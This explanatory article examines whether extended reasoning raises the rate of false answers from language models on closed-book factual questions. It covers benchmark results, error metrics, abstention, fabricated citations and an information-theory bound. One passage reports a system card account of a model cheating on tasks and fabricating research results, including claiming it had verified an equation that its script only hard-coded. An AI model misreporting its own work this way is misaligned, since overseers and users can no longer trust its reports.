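# Why longer reasoning may make language models fabricate more, compared with false memories created by elaboration in people

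## What do extended reasoning, fabrication and elaboration mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false facts with no sign of doubt. Many recent models also write out long working text before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. On simple factual questions, however, the extra text is sometimes accompanied by more false answers. Psychologists have long studied a possible parallel in people, who can imagine an event that never happened and later remember it as real. It is an open question whether the two effects have a common explanation or only look alike.

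*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open model released by OpenAI. The model was asked which year AAAI, a professional society for artificial intelligence, had honoured a particular researcher. With little room to reason, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. With more room, its reasoning began with "maybe in 2005", mentioned the researcher's CV and a list of fellows on the society's website, neither of which it could open, and concluded "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The answer was wrong. Similarly, a person who keeps picturing a childhood trip that never happened, adding the weather and then the car, may become fairly sure that it did. This is one example from one model, and the paper describes the pattern only as consistent with confirmation bias, the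 tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" has 0.33. Adding the model's own output, "all", is the only change to the text before the next step, and it raises the probability of "the" to 0.77.

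A language model draws token *i* from the distribution P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), where the earlier tokens include the user's question and everything the model has generated since. No step in this process tests a token for truth before later tokens depend on it. The model can generate a sentence that questions an earlier one, but it does so by the same process.

Models learn facts while learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from this training alone, without search or documents. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model will give the right name a much higher probability than any other. When it is asked for the year of an obscure award, the training text may have contained nothing useful, but the model still assigns a probability to every year, and some year will be the most probable. "I don't know" is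 another string of tokens that competes with the years on probability.

### Reasoning traces and how to lengthen them

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates to work on a question before giving its final answer. Given a question *q*, the model first generates a trace *r* from P(r | q) and then an answer *a* from P(a | q, r), so anything in the trace can influence the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace is usually between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens long. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API cannot see these tokens, but the tokens still take up space in the context window, the span of text the model can condition on.

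Reasoning effort is a setting or budget that controls how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's settings run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar scale for Claude. At "low" the model skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at "max" it always reasons, with no limit on depth. The length of the reasoning still varies between questions at the same level. Anthropic says the chosen level also becomes part of the prompt, so if answers in an experiment change between low and high effort, the cause may be the longer trace or the setting itself.

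A token budget specifies the amount of reasoning as a number of tokens instead of an effort level. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives a minimum budget of 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target, since the model may stop well short of it. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards don't accept token budgets and use effort settings instead, so experiments with token budgets on Claude concern older models.

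Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced budget forcing, in which a program controls the length of a model's reasoning from outside. To shorten the reasoning, the program ends it early. To lengthen it, the program suppresses the special token that would end the reasoning and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues from there. In one example, the model had miscounted the letter r in "raspberry" and corrected the count after "Wait" was appended. This is a favourable case for longer reasoning because the model can recount the letters in the question, whereas it can't find the year of an award by rereading a question about it.

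Later work found that lengthening reasoning this way was unreliable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traced most of the apparent benefit to the cases where a program cut reasoning short, which made models do worse and longer traces look better by comparison. Repeated use of "Wait" gave erratic results, with the s1 model's performance rising at the fourth and falling at the fifth. The word also prompts the model to reconsider, so budget forcing changes more than the length of reasoning, just as effort settings do.

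Zhao and colleagues used all of these controls across 14 models. They used effort settings for GPT-5 and several others, token budgets for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and budget forcing for open models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The effect on false answers varied by model.

Those models also differ in training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe for a reasoning model as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on prompts paired with appropriate responses. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned s1 on just 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model generates its own responses, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones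 more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this works best in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often verify the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under the name "verifiable rewards", gives a correct answer a fixed reward and anything else zero, so "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

### What counts as fabrication

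A fabrication is a specific factual claim generated by a model that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause. Many papers call this hallucination, though their definitions vary slightly. Zhao and colleagues mean statements that contradict world knowledge, while Hu and colleagues mean plausible but incorrect content. None of these definitions implies an intention to deceive. A lucky guess at a date is an awkward case because it is true but unsupported. Benchmarks score it as correct because it matches the reference answer, so their figures include false answers but not unsupported true ones.

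Where the false claim appears also matters. In the raspberry example the error stayed in the trace, but in the 2005 example the false date passed from the trace into the final answer. Hu and colleagues report another pattern, "think-answer mismatch", in which the final answer contradicts the trace. A longer trace would tend to contain more false claims even if each sentence were as reliable as before, but a user who reads only the final answer might be no worse off.

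Most of the figures on reasoning effort concern final answers. For many commercial models, outsiders can measure little else, because the company hides the trace or shows only a summary. Even a fully visible trace may not accurately show what happened inside the model. Hu and colleagues review experiments in which models reached correct answers after invalid reasoning. A phrase such as "I am fairly sure" in a trace is generated text, and it need not match the probability that the model assigns to the answer.

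### How to count it

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments a second language model compared each final answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or not attempted. (The researchers checked 300 of these labels against human judgements and found two disagreements.) "Not attempted" covers abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Several measures follow from these labels:

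- Accuracy is the number of correct answers as a share of all questions.
- The hallucination ratio is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions.
- Error among attempted answers is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model tried to answer.
- The AA-Omniscience rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. It comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions built by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

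Suppose that a model faces the same 100 questions at two effort levels and gives no partly correct answers.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Abstained | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Hallucination ratio | 20% | 35% |
| Error among attempted answers | 33% (20 of 60) | 44% (35 of 80) |
| AA-Omniscience rate | 33% (20 of 60) | 64% (35 of 55) |

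At high effort, the model abstains on 20 fewer questions and gives 5 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. Accuracy therefore rises, but Jackson and colleagues also compute an index that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones per 100 questions, and it falls from 20 to 10.

Zhao and colleagues split the hallucination ratio into two factors:

hallucination ratio = share of questions attempted × error among attempted answers

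At low effort this gives 60% × 33% = 20%, and at high effort 80% × 44% = 35%. Both factors went up, but the second may have done so only because the newly attempted questions were harder. In that case, the model could be as reliable as before on the questions it was already answering.

Whether one model "hallucinates more" than another can also depend on the error measure. A second model might answer 60 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and abstain on 20. Its hallucination ratio would be 20%, the same as the first model's at low effort. Its error rate among attempted answers would be lower than the first model's, at 25%, but its AA-Omniscience rate would be higher, at 50%, because more correct answers leave fewer non-correct responses in the denominator.

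Accuracy and hallucination rates diverge in the same way in real results. When Jackson and colleagues published their benchmark, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but their AA-Omniscience hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. This means they answered roughly 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

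Instructions affect abstention too. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped it for those two. Comparisons between models are therefore less reliable than comparisons of one model at different effort levels. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy, hallucination and abstention together, because the other measures can be calculated from these three when no answers are partly correct.

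### The comparison with human memory

In memory research, elaboration means adding detail, imagery or explanation to an event or idea. Imagination inflation is a rise in people's confidence that an event happened after they have imagined it. In forced-fabrication experiments, witnesses must invent answers about things they did not see, and researchers test their memory later. People who remember the invented details have to judge where they came from, a process psychologists call source monitoring, or reality monitoring when the choice is between something perceived and something imagined. Someone who misjudges the source mistakes an invention for a memory of the event. In the proposed comparison, a reasoning trace is a form of elaboration. The model generates a tentative answer and adds details around it, then bases its final answer on all of this text as though some of it were evidence.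 The model itself does not change while it reasons, so any similar effect would have to come from the trace rather than from an altered memory, as it does in a person.

Several mechanisms could link longer reasoning to more fabrication, and more than one may operate at once:

- Longer reasoning may lead a model to attempt questions on which it would otherwise have abstained. Some of the added answers will be wrong, even if nothing in the trace resembles a false memory.
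- Training may be responsible. A model that earned rewards for correct answers and nothing for abstaining may have become more likely to answer in general, whatever the length of its trace.
- Errors may compound, with one false claim making later false claims more likely because every later token depends on it.
- The trace may drift by association, away from what the question or evidence supports and towards what is merely related to it. The human counterpart is spreading activation, the theory that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve.
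- The model may treat its own guesses as evidence, so that "maybe in 2005" counts later in the trace as a reason to answer 2005. This is the closest analogue of a source-monitoring error.

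## Does the same model fabricate more when it reasons for longer?

All of these explanations depend on longer reasoning increasing fabrication. Researchers have tested this in more than 20 models by giving each model the same questions several times and changing only how much it reasons. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the two usually differ in training as well. The share of wrong answers rose in many of the models tested, changed little or erratically in others, and fell in a few.

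### Fourteen models on three benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments between June 2025 and March 2026, using three sets of closed-book questions. They drew 800 questions at random from SimpleQA, which covers single facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. They took another 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions read like search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require a model to combine facts. For example, to identify the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Pablo Picasso died, a model must first recall the year. Extra reasoning can help more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA, where each answer depends on recalling a single fact.

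The researchers ran five OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and xAI's Grok-3 mini at low and high. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoning budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 1,024 to 4,096. For five smaller open models, they used budget forcing, adding the word "Wait" up to 12 times to extend their reasoning.

Every model except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 was told to answer only when sure. Claude was told in its prompt to use its entire thinking budget.

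Longer reasoning produced few additional correct answers. When o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but gained nothing more at high effort, where their traces more than doubled in length again. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points while its reasoning nearly tripled in length.

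Wrong answers changed more. The table gives the change in the hallucination ratio on SimpleQA for eight of the models.

| Model | What the researchers varied | Change in hallucination ratio (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Effort | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | Effort | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | Effort | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Effort | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token budget | more than +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Token budget | little change |
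| Grok-3 mini | Effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Added "Wait" | more than −12 |

The remaining six models showed no consistent trend. GPT-5 mini's increase came as its average reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. A ratio of around 25% on 800 questions has a sampling error of roughly plus or minus 3 points, so the larger changes in the table are well beyond what chance would produce. The decrease for Grok-3 mini is less certain. It was 8 points on FACTS Parametric but only 1.7 on FRAMES, and the 1.7-point drop could easily be noise.

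R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is the clearest case of longer reasoning reducing fabrication. Its ratio also fell by about 8 points on the other two benchmarks. But it started from a high level, and it still gave more wrong answers after improving than comparable open models such as Qwen3-8B. As with Grok-3 mini, most of the reduction came from abstaining more often rather than recalling more facts.

How the reasoning is lengthened also seems to matter. All the clear increases came from effort settings or token budgets. Zhao and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of five models by adding "Wait", and none became consistently worse. This might be because a high effort setting changes how readily a model answers, apart from any effect of the longer text. The difference might equally come from the models, since the five were all small open models from two related groups, and nobody ran GPT-5 with added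 "Wait"s to compare.

Two further checks suggest that the choice of questions and the wording of the prompt don't fully explain the result. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash again gave more wrong answers as they reasoned longer. The researchers also gave four models the SimpleQA questions without inviting them to abstain. Wrong answers were then far more common at every reasoning length, exceeding 90% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the four models improved steadily with more reasoning. Rates that high leave little room for an increase, so this second check is better for showing that longer reasoning didn't help than for testing whether it did harm.

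A model can give more wrong answers without getting worse overall if it also gives more correct ones. Zhao and colleagues also calculated an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold, so on that measure a few extra correct answers roughly offset the extra wrong ones. The wrong answers would matter more to a user who would much rather hear "I don't know" than a false date.

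### Starting to reason and reasoning for longer

The starting point matters in the Gemini 2.5 experiment because a budget of 256 tokens was often too small for the models to finish reasoning. One FRAMES question asks who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, ran out of room and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Its hallucination ratio on FRAMES fell as the budget grew, and right answers replaced most of the wrong ones it stopped giving.

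Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often when its reasoning was cut short. A larger budget let it finish and give an answer, sometimes a false one. Both models therefore changed between 256 and 512 tokens because they could finish their reasoning, which is different from continuing to reason after reaching a conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues also compared six models on two benchmarks with reasoning switched off, or nearly off, and with it on at its lowest setting. Switching it on reduced the hallucination ratio in eight of the 12 comparisons. For GPT-5 on SimpleQA, the ratio fell from 24.5% to 14.9% while accuracy rose from 20% to 41%. For GPT-5 mini, it fell from 82% to 41%. Qwen3-8B's ratio fell from 77% to 30% with no gain in accuracy, so the model must have been abstaining on questions it had previously got wrong.

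Both models gave fewer wrong answers to SimpleQA questions at low reasoning effort than with almost no reasoning, but more again at high effort. GPT-5 mini's error rate fell from 82% to 41%, then rose to more than 55%. GPT-5's fell from about 25% to 15%, then rose to about 24%. At high effort, GPT-5 was wrong about as often as with almost no reasoning, but it was right about twice as often. Comparing reasoning with no reasoning can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing high effort with low, even when both measurements are correct.

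GPT-5 on FRAMES, Claude Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA and Gemini 2.5 Flash on both benchmarks did not show the initial improvement. Gemini's ratio on SimpleQA rose from 29% to 48%. Without reasoning, it had abstained on more than 58% of the questions, so it had few wrong answers that reasoning could eliminate. Claude's ratio rose from 37.5% to 46.3%, but only the prompt for the reasoning condition included an instruction to use the whole thinking budget, so the prompt may have contributed to the rise.

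### More computation without a longer closed-book trace

A longer trace also uses more computation, and two of Zhao and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effect of length from that of computation. In one, they drew up to 15 separate answers from the same model and took a majority vote, so each trace stayed short while the total amount of reasoning grew as much as fifteenfold. The hallucination ratio fell in all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. GPT-5 mini's ratio had risen when the additional reasoning went into a single trace. However, voting does more than add computation, because it also discards a guess that appears in only one of 15 answers.

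The other experiment gave GPT-5 mini a search tool and 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of obscure questions that combine several clues. One asks for a 1980s animated film, identified only through an article about its allegory whose author has the same name as a medal winner. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by more than 10 points. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut the hallucination ratio from 17% to 8%. More reasoning also meant more searching, so the model was gathering evidence as it went, whereas in a closed-book test everything it adds to its trace comes from the model itself.

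### Results by effort on AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA and the other two benchmarks come from 2024 and 2025, and most of the models Zhao and colleagues tested are no longer current. AA-Omniscience gives a wider view because Artificial Analysis runs it on many models at more than one effort level. The early 2026 results table that Jackson and colleagues published with the benchmark includes 11 models at two or more levels of reasoning, not counting settings that turn reasoning off or nearly off.

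The benchmark's own hallucination rate was higher at the higher reasoning level for all 11 models. That rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it can go up when a model improves. The hallucination ratio is that rate multiplied by the share of responses that were not correct. The table shows the rate and the ratio for seven of the models ("xhigh" is an extra-high setting).

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | AA-Omniscience rate | Hallucination ratio |
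|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | low → high | 37% → 41% | 76% → 82% | 47% → 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | medium → high | 22% → 24% | 42% → 54% | 33% → 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium → xhigh | 38% → 44% | 61% → 80% | 38% → 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | low → high | 14% → 16% | 87% → 94% | 74% → 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | low → high | 16% → 22% | 78% → 91% | 66% → 72% |
| Nova 2.0 Omni (Amazon) | low → medium | 18% → 18% | 84% → 92% | 68% → 76% |
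| Gemini 3 Pro | low → high | 47% → 56% | 85% → 91% | 45% → 40% |

By this measure, wrong answers increased in 10 of the 11 models, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. With 6,000 questions, even a 3-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance, though GPT-5's increase is small enough that it might be. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, which at high effort answered 9 more questions in every 100 correctly and 5 fewer wrongly. Its AA-Omniscience rate went up anyway, because it rarely abstained on the questions it still couldn't answer. Anyone reading only the published rate would conclude that longer reasoning had made Gemini 3 Pro fabricate more.

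The models included in both sets of tests fabricated more when they reasoned for longer, but the size of the increase differed between the tests. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 25 points on SimpleQA and 5 on AA-Omniscience, where the model at low effort was already answering almost nine questions in ten, most of them wrongly. For GPT-5, it was 9 points on SimpleQA and about 1 on AA-Omniscience. An estimate of how much extra reasoning raises fabrication in a given model therefore means little without the benchmark and prompt used.

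The share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience also fell and then rose as two models reasoned more. GPT-5 mini answered 72% of questions wrongly at minimal effort, 33% at medium and 41% at high. GPT-5.2 answered 43% wrongly with no reasoning, 38% at medium effort and 45% at xhigh. GPT-5's share fell from 62% at minimal effort to 47% at low and then levelled off.

Turning on reasoning mostly helped Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42% of the questions incorrectly without reasoning and 33% with reasoning at maximum effort. But the same change raised the share of incorrect answers from 37% to 42% for Kimi K2.5 and from 52% to 69% for GLM-4.6, two Chinese open models, even though both also answered more questions correctly.

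Some of these results are the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. In their experiment, turning reasoning on increased wrong answers on SimpleQA for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AA-Omniscience, it reduced wrong answers from 32% to 22% for Claude and from 69% to 53% for Gemini. The questions, prompts and budgets all differed, so it isn't possible to say which difference reversed the effect. For Gemini, the most likely explanation is a difference in how often it abstained. It abstained on most questions without reasoning when Zhao and colleagues told it to answer only when sure, but it attempted nearly every question on AA-Omniscience.

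### The newest models

Evidence on models from the second half of 2026 is thinner. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues report a net score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra at high effort and 43 at xhigh. The net score is the number of correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. On the revised benchmark that Artificial Analysis released in October, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of questions correctly at xhigh effort and 68% at maximum. Near the top of the scale, more effort seems to improve performance on closed-book questions very little.

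Neither pair of figures shows whether fabrication rose or fell. A net score falls by one point whether a model gives two more correct answers and three more wrong ones, or one fewer correct answer and the same number of wrong ones. An accuracy figure leaves out wrong answers. These comparisons also begin at a level of effort where GPT-5 and the older models had already stopped improving, so they can't show whether the newest models still have a low point at moderate effort.

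OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that family of models, compares factual errors in ChatGPT between GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but not between reasoning effort levels. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tasks or fabricated research results when OpenAI's staff used it for coding and research. In one case, the model changed a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had simply assigned the expected value. OpenAI describes such behaviour as rare and suspects that it is partly caused by the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which the company's staff use widely.

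This cause is only suspected, because OpenAI did not report running the same tasks at lower effort. Its staff may choose the highest setting for harder tasks, which leave more room for false claims of success. Missing knowledge can't explain these fabrications, as it could a wrong date on SimpleQA, because the model was reporting on its own work and had the means to check it.

### References that have to meet a condition

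Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, studied references to papers that don't exist, a kind of fabrication that benchmarks of short questions don't test. He asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The articles had to come from peer-reviewed journals, and the models had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the most famous papers usually didn't qualify. The instructions didn't allow the models to answer "I don't know".

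The study compares each model with itself at two reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 ran with no reasoning and at medium effort, and Gemini 3 Flash ran at its minimal and high levels. Gemini's minimal level makes reasoning unlikely but does not rule it out. Twenty students then looked up the 250 references from each condition on Google Scholar. The first three rows below use Niimi's categories, and the last counts invented papers together with real papers cited with any wrong detail.

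| References out of 250 | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real papers that broke the journals-only rule | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real papers altered to look like journal articles | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Invented papers | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Any false detail, including invented papers | 110 | 84 | 92 | 127 |

With reasoning, both models followed the rule much more often, but they also altered and invented more references. One altered reference had the right title and authors for Autoformer, a forecasting method presented at the NeurIPS conference, but placed the paper in an IEEE journal with a made-up volume and page range. Of the 57 papers that the two models invented with reasoning, 25 were surveys, whose titles are easy to make up for almost any topic.

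Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations of the rule with falsehoods that are harder to detect. The figures support this better for Gemini than for GPT-5.2. The increase in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini, and even that result may overstate the certainty because the test treats the ten references in one response as independent. In the last row, GPT-5.2 produced fewer references with anything wrong when it reasoned, while Gemini produced more.

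False references replaced only a small share of the rule-breaking ones. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave 154 fewer references that broke the rule and 22 more that were altered or invented. The number with none of Niimi's three types of error rose from 31 to 163. The reasoning version would have been much more useful to someone who needed journal articles, provided they checked each reference.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of following instructions more closely. A model that follows the journals-only rule more strictly will drop familiar conference papers and look for journal articles instead, and if it doesn't know enough suitable ones, it has to alter or invent references to reach ten. Niimi did not examine the reasoning traces or run the same prompt with permission to return fewer than ten articles. If the extra fabrications disappeared under that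 prompt, the demand for ten would be a large part of the cause. The experiment compares little or no reasoning with a good deal of it, so it doesn't show whether a model that already reasons would fabricate more if it reasoned for longer.

### No general law of length

These results rule out the claim that more reasoning always makes a model less truthful. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a wider literature. Yu, Li and colleagues searched 58 sources and found no comparison in which one specified change, with everything else held equal, made a model better at reasoning and less reliable about facts. Their question is narrower than the one here, since extra reasoning could increase fabrication without improving reasoning ability, and they stress that the missing evidence leaves the trade-off unresolved. But they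 also describe the effect of larger reasoning budgets within a model as non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction as the budget grows.

The evidence does support an increase under particular conditions. On closed-book questions, raising the effort of a model that is already reasoning has usually produced more wrong answers in OpenAI's models from o3-mini to GPT-5.2, and in several models from other companies. The increase has ranged from about 1 point to 25. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-3 mini instead gave fewer wrong answers at higher effort, as did GPT-5 mini when it could search.

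## Is the increase explained by more attempts to answer?

Longer reasoning may make a model more willing to answer, so it attempts questions it would otherwise have declined and gets many of them wrong. This is the simplest explanation for the increase, and it doesn't involve memory. The evidence mostly supports it as a description of what changes, but provides much less information about why the change happens.

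### Splitting the increase into two parts

The hallucination ratio is the answer rate (the share of questions that a model attempts) multiplied by the error rate among those answers. The table splits Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience results into these two rates. The figures could be off by a percentage point or two because they are calculated from rounded percentages and leave out partly correct answers.

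| Model | Effort | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | low → high | 84% → 90% | 56% → 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | medium → high | 55% → 65% | 60% → 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium → xhigh | 76% → 89% | 50% → 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | low → high | 88% → 95% | 84% → 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | low → high | 82% → 94% | 80% → 77% |
| Nova 2.0 Omni | low → medium | 86% → 94% | 79% → 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low → high | 92% → 96% | 49% → 42% |

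All seven models answered more questions at the higher level. In six of them, the error rate among answers barely changed, so the extra attempts account for nearly all of the increase in wrong answers. If GPT-5.2's error rate had stayed at exactly 50%, answering more often would still have raised its hallucination ratio from 38% to about 45%, the ratio observed. The seventh, Gemini 3 Pro, became accurate enough that its ratio fell despite the extra attempts.

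Most of the added answers from GPT-5 mini and Nova 2.0 Omni were wrong, but GPT-5 gave 4 more correct answers per 100 questions and 2 more wrong ones.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports an experiment in which a prompt made a model more willing to answer. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once with no instruction about guessing and once with an instruction to always give its best guess.

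| | No instruction | Told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| Not answered | 63.2% | 1.5% |

About nine in ten of the added answers were wrong. The error rate among answers also rose, from 57% to 78%, because the model's best guess was poor on most of the questions it had declined. A rise in that rate alone therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors on questions a model would otherwise have answered correctly.

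### Which questions changed

Changes on individual questions can cancel out in overall percentages, so Zhao and colleagues also compared answers question by question. For each question that a model got wrong at only one of the two reasoning levels, they checked whether its response at the other level was correct or an abstention.

For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort came from questions that the model had declined at low effort, and 5.0% replaced correct answers. On the other two benchmarks, more than 85% of its new wrong answers came from questions it had declined. GPT-5 mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern, though the Gemini comparison was between reasoning budgets of 256 and 512 tokens, and the smaller one often cut the reasoning off.

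In the two models that fabricated less when they reasoned for longer, abstentions replaced most of the wrong answers that disappeared. The share was 93.1% for Grok-3 mini at high effort on SimpleQA and 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, by contrast, correct answers replaced 71.5% of the wrong answers that disappeared between 256 and 512 tokens.

These percentages are less decisive than they look, because a new wrong answer can replace only a correct answer or an abstention, and a model that knows few of the answers will have many more abstentions to replace. If a model declined 90 questions for every 10 it got right, about 90% of new wrong answers would come from the declined questions even if the changes between two runs were random. The size of the overall change is stronger evidence. Wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points on SimpleQA with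 no consistent change in accuracy, so its abstentions must have fallen by a similar amount.

The analysis also leaves out questions that a model got wrong at both effort levels. If a model gave a wrong date tentatively at low effort and a wrong date with an elaborate justification at high effort, neither the hallucination ratio nor this comparison would show the difference.

Abstention also explains most of the benefit of majority voting. On SimpleQA, when a vote over 15 short traces removed a wrong answer, it replaced it with an abstention 74% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 97% for Qwen3-8B. This is probably because wrong guesses about an obscure date, for example, are spread over many years, while all abstentions count as the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds of the removed errors became correct answers.

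### Why extra reasoning adds few correct answers

More attempts would do less harm if longer reasoning also made the answers better. Zhao and colleagues prove that longer reasoning can improve answers only up to a limit when a model has no access to outside information.

They begin with an idealised kind of question called an arbitrary fact, taken from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with another. A stranger's birthday is close to this ideal, since you can't work it out from a million other birthdays or by thinking hard about the person's name.

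The next step is to trace how the true answer could affect what the model outputs. Call the true answer A, the trained model M, everything the model generates while working on the question T, and its final output R. The true answer can influence the output only through training:

A → M → T → R

The arrows mean that each item depends on earlier ones only through the item just before it. After training, the model generates the same text with the same probabilities whether the birthday is really in March or October.

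Mutual information, written I(A; R), measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero if R reveals nothing about A. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds that information about the start of such a chain can't increase along the way:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

The final output therefore can't contain more information about the birthday than the trained model does, however long the trace is. The same limit applies to voting over many short traces, or to any other method that only reruns the model.

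Fano's inequality turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers, then:

probability that R is not the true answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

If the training text never mentioned someone's birthday, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, ignoring leap years. The bound is then 1 − log 2 / log 365, so the model must fail at least about 88% of the time. A uniform guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time. The bound is lower because the proof subtracts the log 2 term to allow for uncertainty about whether the output is right. The term doesn't mean that the model has a 12% chance of success. The bound becomes looser still when training provides some information about the answer. If training had revealed the month but not the day, the bound would fall to about 46%, although the best guess would still be wrong about 97% of the time.

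Fano's inequality counts an abstention as a failure to give the right answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore derive a second version for wrong answers alone:

hallucination ratio ≥ answer rate − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For unknown birthdays, the subtracted term is about 12%. A model that answers half of the questions about them must therefore give wrong answers to at least 38% of all the questions, and a model that answers 90% must give wrong answers to at least 78%. If a model answers more questions without having learned more, the minimum share of wrong answers also rises.

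The bound doesn't predict that the answer rate will rise, since a model that declined every question about an unknown birthday at every effort level would still satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say they observed the change in answer rate rather than deriving it.

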